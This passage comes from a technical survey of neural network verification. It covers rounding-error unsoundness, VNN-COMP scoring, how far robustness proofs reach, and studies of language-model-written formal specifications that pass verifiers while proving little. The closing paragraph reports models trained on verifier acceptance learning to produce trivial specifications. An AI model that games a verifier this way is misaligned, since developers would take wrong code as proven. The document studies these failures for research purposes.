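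Jia and Rinard used networks they had trained in the normal way to resist attack, so this failure can affect an honest developer. But the images were extremely close to the limit of what the verifier would certify. The search adjusted their brightness in steps of about one ten-millionth, and an image from a camera would rarely fall that close to the limit by chance. A verifier could exclude these cases by requiring a margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error, if someone had proved how large that error can be. Jia and Rinard ask for verifiers to model rounding either accurately or conservatively, and such a margin would be one conservative way to do it.

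*No Soundness in the Real World* draws a distinction that makes the problem clearer. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the exact real-number output. It is *practically sound* if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. To prove robustness in the practical sense, a verifier must show that:

for every x within ε of x₀ that the machine can represent, and every margin z that the environment can produce for x, z is not negative.

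The words "every margin" are necessary because the same input can give different results on different runs. Verifying in exact arithmetic does not solve the problem, because the proof would still be about the real-number network.

Careful verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up. This guarantees that the interval contains the exact value, and also the machine's result if the machine adds in the same order as the verifier. If the machine uses another order, its result may fall outside the interval. In single precision, computing 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right involves no rounding, so the verifier's interval is exactly [2, 2]. A machine that starts with 2²⁴, adds 1 twice and then subtracts 2²⁴ rounds away both 1s and gets 0. A practically sound verifier would have to find the order that gives the lowest result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does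 not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that no fast general method exists.

The experiments used altered versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each version is 98.11 per cent accurate in some computing environments, but its accuracy can fall to 0.11 per cent in others, depending on the number format or the order of addition. For the versions that depend on order, the experiments covered eight environments: two software libraries, each on an ordinary processor and a GPU, with 1 or 10 images at a time. Eight verifiers, in ten configurations, then checked 100 images. A configuration passed only if it certified none of them.

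| What the altered network depends on | Environments in which its accuracy collapsed | Verifier configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit for one version, 64-bit for the other | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, first version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, second version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, third version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

None of the verifiers was practically sound. Their success on the first order-dependent network is little evidence of practical soundness, because that network also misclassifies images when computed in exact real numbers, so even a verifier that is only theoretically sound should reject it. On the third network, the verifiers failed because they ignored an order of addition that some other machine might use. This failure is less alarming because the network's accuracy did not fall in any of the eight environments.

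The environments also differed in ways a user might not think to record, such as batch size. On a GPU with PyTorch, the first order-dependent network was 0.11 per cent accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 per cent accurate in batches of ten. A tester who used only batches of ten would have missed the problem.

Szász and colleagues built these networks to mislead verifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how often verifiers fail on ordinary networks. It matters most to anyone who relies on a verifier's certification to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. A team that verifies a network it trained itself mainly has to worry about inputs close to the edge of what the verifier can prove.

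### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on the same networks and questions every year since 2020. In July 2026, 13 tools competed, and the main track contained 3,373 questions. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. A tool that guesses gains points on average only if more than 93.75 per cent of its guesses are right.

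This penalty deters false proofs only if somebody can expose them. The organisers usually do not know the right answers, so they accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The 2023 benchmark about Vision Transformers showed this weakness again in 2026, when a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions. α,β-CROWN reported 123, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT therefore scored highest on this benchmark, although it finished tenth overall and gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may all be correct, but the competition had no way to distinguish them from false proofs like those Marabou reported in 2023.

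Even a counterexample can be hard to judge. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that some counterexamples violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. This difference was unintended. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, first requiring an exact violation and then also accepting inputs that came within 0.000001 of one.

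The second scoring had a serious flaw, because its tolerance in effect changed the property being checked. Suppose a property requires the output to stay positive, and the smallest output in the region is 0.0000004. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.000001, the input that gives this output counts as a violation, and a verifier with a correct proof loses 150 points.

Ladner and colleagues describe the rule that replaced it in 2026. The organisers run each claimed counterexample on an ordinary processor with a fixed version of the software. The input must lie exactly within the permitted region. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is valid and shows that any claimed proof of the property is wrong. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still earns its 10 points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools' proofs. Two tools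 can therefore give opposite answers to the same question and both score full marks. The organisers call the rule a compromise because the fixed software also rounds numbers, so a borderline case could have a different result on another setup.

The two reports publish the number of incorrect results for each tool in the main track:

| Tool | 2025, exact scoring | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
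| Agate | Did not enter | Did not enter | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | Did not enter | Did not enter | 14 |
| ACT | Did not enter | Did not enter | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Vibecheck, Bright and n2v, which entered only in 2026, had no incorrect results.

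These figures include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate accounts for 955 of the 1,135 incorrect results in 2026, and its developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that prepared counterexamples for submission. The competition's results support this explanation. On a sentence-classification benchmark, for example, other tools found valid counterexamples to 662 properties, and Agate received 661 penalties. Agate had probably found that these properties were false but written out the counterexamples incorrectly. If it had run each counterexample through the network before submitting it, it could have answered "unknown" for the invalid ones without a penalty.

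The totals for NeuralSAT and nnenum do not show which type of error each tool made. Most of their penalties came from the same benchmark about sentences, but eight of NeuralSAT's came from a new version of SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN's only penalty also came from that benchmark, which its own team had proposed.

Without Agate, the total rose from 62 in 2025 under exact scoring to 180 in 2026. This does not mean that verifiers became less reliable, because there were also more tools and more questions, and the rule for counterexamples had changed. The rule alone can make a large difference. In 2025, a tolerance of one millionth raised the total from 62 to 495 with no change in any tool's answers. SobolBox accounted for most of that increase, with 382 proofs that counted as correct under exact scoring and incorrect with the tolerance.

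### Remedies and their limits

A verifier could supply evidence for its proofs, as it already does for counterexamples. In the branch-and-bound example above, the evidence would be the two halves of the input range with a lower bound for each. A small separate program could confirm that the halves cover the whole range and that both bounds are right. Users would then have to trust only this checker, not the verifier, its libraries or its solver. Such a check would have caught the pooling bug, provided the checker did not take its description of pooling layers from auto_LiRPA.

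Proof-producing verifiers exist, but *SoundnessBench* points out that each works only with its own underlying tool, so it cannot check most other verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues, and Ladner and colleagues a year later, set a long-term goal of requiring proofs from every competitor. Such proofs are needed more as language models write more of the verifiers. Two researchers had Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in 2026. The competition recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck, but its rules also count an undetected false proof as correct. A checkable proof would remove that doubt, but it would still apply only to real-number arithmetic unless the checker also modelled the machine's arithmetic.

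Fixed-point networks deal with that second problem. They store each number as a whole number of small units, such as 1/256, so addition is exact and its order does not matter. Multiplication may still need rounding, but engineers can strictly bound the error. *No Soundness in the Real World* accepts that practically sound verification is possible for such networks. Jia and Rinard also recommend them.

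The verifier must also prove that no sum exceeds the largest number the machine can store. Hoare's toy machine stores numbers up to 3 and replaces anything higher with 3. On that machine, 3 + 1 − 1 gives 2 but 3 − 1 + 1 gives 3, so the order of operations matters again. Converting an existing network to fixed point also changes its outputs slightly, so a proof about the original does not carry over and the developers have to verify the converted network.

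Another approach keeps floating-point numbers but always carries out the operations in the same order, with the same precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation is practically sound for sums if it follows the same steps as the machine. A proof about a network then applies to only one environment. A new chip, a software update or a different batch size may change the order, so that the proof no longer applies but no error is reported. The software that runs the network would need to check its environment when it starts, and refuse to run or mark its results as unverified if anything had changed. Fixing the order also limits the freedom to reorder operations, which helps make GPUs fast.

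The most direct remedy is to verify the code that computes the network, including every rounding step. Some solvers can model floating-point arithmetic exactly. But according to Jia and Rinard, in 2020 the solvers that network verifiers used all worked with inexact arithmetic for speed, and nobody had applied existing methods of analysing rounding errors to the millions of operations in a network. A proof about the code would also have to cover the compiled program or trust the compiler, and compiled code sometimes picked the wrong tokens for Claude.

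## How many inputs a neural network proof covers

A proof of local robustness covers only the images in one small region, even if the verifier has no bugs and the machine's arithmetic matches the proof. The value of such proofs in deployment depends on how many incoming images fall inside a verified region.

### Verified accuracy

Developers usually check the neighbourhoods of many test images and report the *verified accuracy*, or certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, designers would like to know about every "relevant" neighbourhood. "Relevant" has no formal definition, so they use a test set instead.

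Each proof is a mathematical result, but the percentage is an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Suppose the proof succeeds for 90 of 100 images. The Wilson interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a proportion, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a sample proportion of p = 0.9 from n = 100 images, the 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval (z = 1.96) runs from about 83 to 94 per cent. It applies only to images drawn independently in the same way as the sample. A hundred consecutive frames from one car journey are so alike that they carry much less information than a hundred separate photographs.

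Some samples are much smaller. Ladner and colleagues describe a traffic-sign benchmark whose designers drew three test images for each network and tried five values of ε on each. If all three proofs succeed for a given ε, the interval runs from 44 to 100 per cent.

The Vision Transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple method could already verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs out of 200 therefore do not estimate the verified accuracy of the benchmark's networks on ordinary test images.

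With 10,000 images, the sampling error falls to about one percentage point, and the questions the verifier leaves undecided can matter more than that error. Ladner and colleagues report these results for four networks that classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set. The last column adds the undecided share to the verified accuracy.

| Network | ε | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Undecided | Most it could be |
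|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At ε = 2/255, the wide network's verified accuracy is almost six points lower than the other network's, but the wide network may be more robust. α,β-CROWN timed out on more of its images. Verified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network.

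The figure also applies only to one trained network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that it varies strongly when developers repeat the training with a different random seed, so they need to measure it again after retraining. The figure is not a failure rate either, because a network may label an image correctly even when the proof fails.

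### The volume of a region

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel's brightness is a number from 0 to 1, all possible images form a cube with 784 dimensions and a volume of 1. With ε = 0.1, each pixel can vary over a range at most 0.2 wide, so one region has a volume of at most:

0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸

The regions around all 60,000 training images would together fill less than 10⁻⁵⁴³ of the cube.

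Volume is a poor measure of practical coverage because nearly every point in the cube looks like television static rather than anything a person would write on a form. Handwritten digits occupy a tiny part of the cube, and small regions could in principle contain most of them. A better measure is the share of new images, which the developers did not use to build the regions, that fall inside a verified region.

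### Regions around training images

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) used the neighbourhoods of the MNIST training images as the specification, which covered 0 per cent of the unseen test images.

The main reason is that distance here means the largest change to any one pixel. Moving the stroke of a handwritten digit 1 one pixel to the right changes some pixels from black to white, so the distance between the two images is close to 1, although they look almost identical. Geng and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of images of the same digit. For each digit, even the smallest distance was well above 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verifier competition.

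Increasing ε does not solve the problem. Geng and colleagues took a training image of a 1 and found another image, within a distance of 0.2, that the network labelled as an 8. No proof can succeed for a region that contains this counterexample. An unseen test image whose nearest training image was the same 1 lay much further away, so a region around that 1 large enough to include other people's handwriting would also include the network's mistake.

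Geng and colleagues therefore define regions by which neurons in the network are "on" and which are "off". A ReLU neuron is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. For each neuron, they count how many training images of a 1 turn it on. With a threshold δ of 0.99, the *activation pattern* includes the neuron as on if at least 99 per cent of the images turn it on, and as off if at most 1 per cent do. It leaves out all other neurons. A verifier then tries to prove that the network labels every image that matches the pattern as a 1, however far the image is from the training data.

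| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it | Does the network label every image that follows it as a 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 | No |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 | Yes, proved |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 | Yes, from the row above |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 | Yes, from the rows above |

Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images follow it. A proof for one row therefore also holds for the rows below. At δ = 0.99, the pattern covers 84 per cent of the test images of a 1, a large improvement on zero. This figure is for the digit 1 only, though the paper's summary gives it as a result for MNIST. The patterns for all ten digits at 0.99 match 7,815 of the 10,000 test images, or 78 per cent, but the 1 is the only digit for which Geng and colleagues report a proof about every image that follows its pattern.

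A more basic limit is that such a proof shows only that the network is consistent, not that it is right, because the specification refers to the network's own neurons. An image that no person would read as a 1 could still produce the pattern, and the theorem guarantees that the network would label it as a 1. Software can easily check whether a new image follows the pattern, and so whether the proof applies to it. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns with as few neurons as possible, because removing a neuron can enlarge the region of inputs that the proof covers.

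The results for CIFAR-10 were weaker. Geng and colleagues took seven photographs on which they knew the network was not robust, and considered only neighbouring images that also followed a pattern. With δ = 0.90 and ε = 0.12, the proof succeeded for three of the seven, and each proof ruled out only one wrong label. The network still mislabels the counterexamples, but the new specification excludes them.

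### Proofs that do not depend on chosen images

A program can instead check each image as it arrives. In the earlier two-pixel example, the margin between "cat" and "dog" is 3a − 2b, which changes by at most 5ε if neither pixel changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.1, any image whose margin is above 0.5 keeps its label throughout its neighbourhood, so the program can certify the image even if it is new. The program can't certify an image with a margin of 0.3.

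Real networks need a comparable bound on how quickly their scores can change. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier programs for this task were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. These programs often relied on approximations that did not guarantee a correct bound. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct. A certificate from it guarantees that the network gives nearby inputs the same label, but the program can also certify an image of static.

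*Global robustness* makes a claim about every pair of neighbouring inputs in a whole range. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls such a property relational because it compares two runs of the network. The claim needs an exception, since any network with two labels must change from one to the other somewhere, and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be as close as anyone likes. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, therefore use this version:

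for all x and y in the input range, if x and y are within ε of each other and the network's confidence in both labels is above τ, the labels are equal.

The best earlier tool had handled networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons. Athavale and colleagues verified a network with 500. It takes 561 sensor measurements, each between −1 and 1, and recognises activities such as walking and standing. With ε = 0.001, they proved the property for τ = 0.6 in 11 seconds. With ε = 0.01, they proved it for τ = 0.9 but found a counterexample for τ = 0.6.

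The property does not limit what the network does when its confidence is low. Athavale and colleagues consider this acceptable if, for example, a person inspects those cases, so the surrounding system has to provide that inspection.

### Aircraft advisories and photographs

The activity-recognition result shows that a proof can cover the whole input range of a network with hundreds of inputs. But that proof doesn't establish which label is correct. To specify the correct answer, engineers need inputs whose meaning they understand.

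ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is the usual example. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation and five possible advisories. Its developers were able to write ten properties in terms of physical quantities. The competition checks the first four on all 45 networks and the others on one network each, for 186 checks in total. Ladner and colleagues say that the original proofs took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each check.

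With so few inputs, a verifier can divide the whole range into smaller boxes. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for 784 pixels gives about 10²³⁶. Good verifiers split only where they need to, but even they cannot cover the full range of 784 pixels by splitting alone. VGGNet-16, an image classifier in the same competition, has 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters. Its benchmark contains 18 questions, each about changes to one photograph.

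The ACAS Xu proofs have limited coverage, however, because each property applies only to certain situations. The proposal for another benchmark, cersyve, lists ACAS Xu among those that check only part of the possible states. Cersyve's own problems cover every state within fixed bounds, for control tasks with two to six state variables. When Athavale and colleagues tested global robustness on an ACAS Xu network, they restricted three of the five inputs to narrow ranges, and the proofs for the lower confidence thresholds still took almost two hours. A verifier can cover a small controller's whole input range, but only if someone writes properties that together cover it.

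### Specifications for cameras

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) finds that a functional specification for images is often impractical. In such cases, one alternative to local robustness is to put an image generator in front of the network, so that the verifier works with a few meaningful inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A competition benchmark does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings.

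When a specification uses an image generator to represent real-world changes, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If it never produces fog, the proof does not apply to fog, so somebody has to compare the generated images with real ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generators in this way, but still calls the gap between formal specifications and real-world changes a crucial open challenge.

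Specifications based on camera movement can also be very narrow. In the MetaRoom benchmark, which concerns robots that recognise objects indoors, typical specifications allow the camera to move by 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or turn by 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera could easily move further than that when a door closes.

A *perception contract* states what engineers assume about a vision system's output, so they don't have to describe the images. For example, they might assume that the system's estimate of a runway's position is never wrong by more than two metres, then prove that the aircraft lands safely under that assumption. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) lists this among several methods that researchers have applied mainly to runway landing and lane tracking. Engineers still need evidence from real images that the two-metre limit holds. *Towards Unified Probabilistic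 Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore combines a proof about a model of the system with a separate check that the model fits the place where the system will operate.

### Neuron coverage

Testers can examine inputs that no proof covers, but they need a way to measure how thorough their tests are. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) explains the usual approach by analogy with code coverage. Tests that execute more of a program's statements are more likely to find its faults, so tests that activate more neurons should find more of a network's faults.

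*Neuron coverage*, which the DeepXplore paper introduced in 2017, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates beyond a chosen threshold. Full coverage is often too easy to reach. In the earlier example ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.9) + 0.05, every permitted x turns on both neurons, so one test gives 100 per cent coverage. The measure also doesn't account for which neurons are active together. An ACAS Xu network's 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, conceivable combinations of on and off, though many can never occur.

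Later measures are finer. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another, surprise coverage, compares the activations from a test with those from the training data. Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC lacks a basic property of a coverage measure, because extra tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with 5 and −5 run first, all four count and the final score is 62.5. If they run last, the score stays at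 100. In the paper's experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42 per cent.

The evidence that coverage predicts faults is mixed. NLC's designers found that many coverage measures gave higher scores to images altered to deceive the network than to ordinary test images, which seems to support a link. But they also altered 1,000 images in a similar way without changing the network's answers. Of the measures they compared, only NLC scored this set below the full set of 10,000 ordinary images. They concluded that the other measures were responding to the alterations rather than to faults.

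Kim and colleagues reject that test as well. The harmless alterations push images towards the point where the network changes its answer. This is a useful place to test, so a higher score for the altered images may be reasonable. A test set of only unusual cases can find many faults while covering little normal behaviour. They also cite a strong correlation between fault detection and Input Domain Coverage, a measure that ignores neurons and counts combinations of image features.

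Some evidence supports particular measures of neural coverage, but researchers do not yet agree on how to judge them. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, consider it limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. Neural coverage is more useful for suggesting where to look for new tests than for deciding when to stop testing.

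### Inputs outside every region

In the traffic-sign benchmark, a network trained on German signs was 96.45 per cent accurate on German signs. Its accuracy fell to 88.17 per cent on Belgian signs and 81.50 per cent on Chinese ones, even though the benchmark excluded types of sign that the German set lacked. A verified accuracy from German test images would be just as unreliable abroad. Every foreign photograph has the right size and valid pixel values, so a simple range check would not detect the difference.

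Software that prepares the input can also take it outside the proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that networks are rarely stand-alone programs. Suppose a program subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and divides by 0.25 before the image reaches the network. If the proof covers changes of 0.1 in the network's input, it covers changes of only 0.025 in the camera's image. If an update removes the division, the network receives different numbers from the same photograph, and these may fall outside the inputs the proof covers.

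The competition's safeNLP benchmark has a similar limit. One of its networks recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark's designers rephrase a sentence in several ways and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that no sentence produces, but a user's wording may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model.

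Missing values are especially dangerous if software replaces them with 0. Suppose a collision-avoidance network receives the direction of another aircraft as an angle, with 0 meaning straight ahead. If the sensor fails and the software fills in 0, the input is within the verified range and the theorem holds, but the network gives advice for an aircraft straight ahead that may not be there. The same kind of error in Cloudflare's older proxy gave every visitor a bot score of 0.

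Zheng and colleagues recommend that a component report "unknown" or a degraded status when observations are missing, an assumption fails or uncertainty is too high. The next part of the system then needs a rule for that answer. The right response depends on what has gone wrong:

| Input | How the component can tell | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated value | A status flag and a time stamp from the sensor | Return "unknown" with the reason, and never substitute a normal value |
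| Value outside the permitted range, or NaN | A range check that passes only valid numbers | Return "unknown" and raise an alarm |
| Valid image outside every verified region | A certificate or activation-pattern check fails | Return the label marked "unproven" |
| Images from a new country, camera or season | A monitor compares recent inputs with the test data | Warn the operators, who must collect new test images |
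| Changed preparation software | Its version differs from the one in the verification record | Refuse to start, or mark every label "unproven" |

Marking a label as unproven is better than always refusing it, because many unproven labels are right. A system that used the first CIFAR-10 network in the earlier table and refused every image without a proof would reject correct labels for 17.5 per cent of all images. A photo library can accept an unproven label, but a vehicle may have to slow down or hand over to a simpler controller when a label is unproven.

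Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues propose a monitor that can switch to a verified backup. The backup must work without the input that failed, because switching does not help if both controllers depend on the same broken camera.

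## Measurements of specifications and proofs written by language models

A task such as "return the largest number in this list" is easy to specify, unlike the content of a photograph. Language models now write programs for tasks like this, and often write the specification and the proof too. A verifier can then confirm that a program meets a specification that nobody has read. Several teams have measured how often these programs pass verification but still do the wrong thing.

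### The largest number in a list

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verified but Vacuous* that a single figure for "verified" programs hides three questions: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the proof is about the intended specification at all, and whether that specification matches what the user wanted.

They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, whose programs can be translated automatically into Python or Rust. They keep the specification in a separate file. To determine whether a proof concerns that specification, they use a quick mechanical check that requires at least one of the program's postconditions to mention a condition or function defined in that file.

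Their example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. The specification file defines a condition called MaxCorrect for the result r. The table extends the example to four versions of a program that always returns 0.

| Postcondition of the program | Definition of MaxCorrect | Verifier | Mechanical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | r is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | Accepts | Fails |
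| r ≥ 0 | r is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | Accepts | Fails |
| MaxCorrect | r ≥ 0 | Accepts | Passes |
| MaxCorrect | r is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | Rejects | Passes |

If MaxCorrect means only r ≥ 0, the program passes both checks. For the list [5, 3, 7] it returns 0. The theorem holds because 0 ≥ 0, but the answer is wrong. A single test that expects 7 for this list would expose the mistake.

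A correct program would also fail verification under the weak condition, because the largest number in [−5, −3] is −3, which is less than 0. The full definition allows no result for an empty list, so the developer still has to decide how to handle that case.

### Results on five benchmarks

Vempaty and colleagues first repeated a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, this time with Claude Opus 4.7. The model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and software translates it into Python. They ran the method ten times on each problem in three sets of short programming exercises: HumanEval (164 problems), LeetCodeDataset (228) and LiveCodeBench v6 (1,055). The last row of the table is calculated from their published counts.

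| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Accepted programs that failed their tests, among those that could be run | 6.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

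On LiveCodeBench, more than a third of the programs that passed verification gave wrong answers or otherwise failed. Measured failure rates also depend on how thorough the tests are. On HumanEval, 92.6 per cent of all attempts passed the basic tests, but only 77.4 per cent passed an extended set.

Most of these programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had little to prove beyond such things as that the program always finishes and never reads outside an array. The prompt may explain the missing postconditions, because the sample program Li and colleagues included in it has none. The sample lists some expected results instead, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting one number, not the method. They did not test how many postconditions Claude would write with a different prompt.

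The 1.9 per cent comes from a mechanical check of the structure of postconditions, which can misjudge their meaning. For a program that should double x, the postcondition r = 2x is a complete specification, but it fails the check because it uses nothing from the separate file. A postcondition that uses a condition from the file passes even if that condition is always true. A safer figure is the 5.3 per cent of accepted HumanEval programs that have any postcondition. Without one, nothing is proved about a program's result, so at most about one in 19 of the accepted programs came with a proof about what it returns.

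Programs with postconditions passed their tests less often than those without, by 14.0 percentage points on HumanEval, 6.5 on LeetCodeDataset and 9.4 on LiveCodeBench. The model may have written postconditions mostly for the harder problems, so these differences don't show that writing a specification makes code worse.

The team's own system, VCG, divides the work among seven AI agents and applies the mechanical check to every component before accepting it. Vempaty and colleagues ran VCG on two sets of Rust problems and tested the results on cases not given to the system.

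| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode part) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 208 | 687 |
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Programs with every component verified and tied to the specification | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Of these, programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

A verified program can fail a test because its specification is too weak, like r ≥ 0, or misstates the problem. It can also fail because the translation from Dafny to Rust is faulty, the code that feeds in the test data garbles it, the program runs out of time, or the expected answer is wrong. The study does not sort the 353 failures by cause, so 11.48 per cent is not the rate of bad specifications.

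The true rate of bad specifications could well be higher, because a correct program can have a weak specification. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed their hidden tests, only 535 also passed a stricter set of checks. These checks include Post2Exe, a tool that runs the postcondition on known right and wrong answers.

The samples are also less informative than their size suggests. Ten attempts at one problem are likely to share a misunderstanding, so the 124 failures could come from as few as 13 problems. All the main results come from one family of models, and the Rust results come from a system the researchers built themselves. They also released MBPP-Rust with the paper.

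### Specifications written beside incorrect code

When a developer asks a language model to write a specification for an existing program, the model can describe what the program does instead of what it should do.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program counts the cells in a rhombus. A rhombus of order 1 is one cell, and each higher order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous shape, so the counts are 1, 5, 13 and so on. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1 for order n. Given only this code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, and the verifier accepted it at once. Given the written requirement as well, GPT-5.5 defined the count step by step, as the requirement does, and the verifier could not prove that this definition agrees with the formula.

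The specification that passed was therefore the less useful one. If the programmer had typed 2n(n + 1) + 1 by mistake, a specification copied from the code would contain the same mistake and still pass. The step-by-step definition would already differ from the faulty program at n = 1, where the program would return 5 instead of 1.

To measure this risk, Wang and colleagues collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems. They knew from the contests' tests that 500 of the programs were correct and 903 were not. They gave three models each program and its requirement, without saying whether the program was correct, and had them write a specification for the verifier Frama-C. A faithful specification should make an incorrect program fail verification.

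| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications with valid syntax, for 903 incorrect programs | 490 | 727 | 513 |
| Incorrect programs that passed verification | 83 | 33 | 69 |
| Passed because the specification followed the code's mistake | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Passed because the specification was too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Specifications classed as faithful | 222 | 235 | 219 |
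| Correct programs that passed verification, out of 500 | 73 | 126 | 78 |

For all three models, false passes came more often from specifications that copied the code's mistake than from specifications that were too weak. This matters for detecting bad specifications, because one that copies a mistake can be long, precise and far from vacuous. The division between the two causes is approximate. The researchers assigned causes automatically, by running up to 40 tests on each specification, and these assignments agreed only moderately with human judgement on a sample.

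With GPT-5.5's specifications, 96 per cent of the incorrect programs failed verification, but so did 75 per cent of the correct ones. Many specifications had invalid syntax, and the verifier could not prove others within 30 seconds.

A pass is more informative than a failure, though how much more depends on the model. Suppose a developer tests equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs. With GPT-5.5, 25.2 per cent of the correct programs and 3.7 per cent of the incorrect ones pass, so the chance that a program that passes is correct is:

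0.252 ÷ (0.252 + 0.037) ≈ 0.87

The same calculation gives 0.67 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 0.61 for GPT-5.4-mini, which is not much better than the 0.5 the developer started with.

Wang and colleagues compare this approach with HoarePrompt, in which a language model reasons about a program's possible states in ordinary language and then judges whether the program is correct. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect programs. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt scored 0.91 and the formal approach scored 0.26, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. But they count the rejection of an incorrect program as a success only if the specification was faithful. Without that condition, the formal approach scores about 0.61. HoarePrompt still scores higher, although it does not prove that its judgments are right.

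Asking the models to revise their specifications after seeing the verifier's output raised the number of correct programs that passed from 277 to 364 across the three models. But on incorrect programs, the number of faithful specifications from GPT-5.5 peaked after the first revision and then declined. An error message from the verifier can mean that either the specification or the program is wrong, and the model has to work out which.

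### Training for acceptance and fixing the contract

Training can also teach a model to write weak specifications. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write Dafny specifications for existing code. When the reward depended only on valid syntax and the verifier's acceptance, more specifications passed but their quality kept falling. The models learned to leave out clauses that might fail and to produce trivial specifications.

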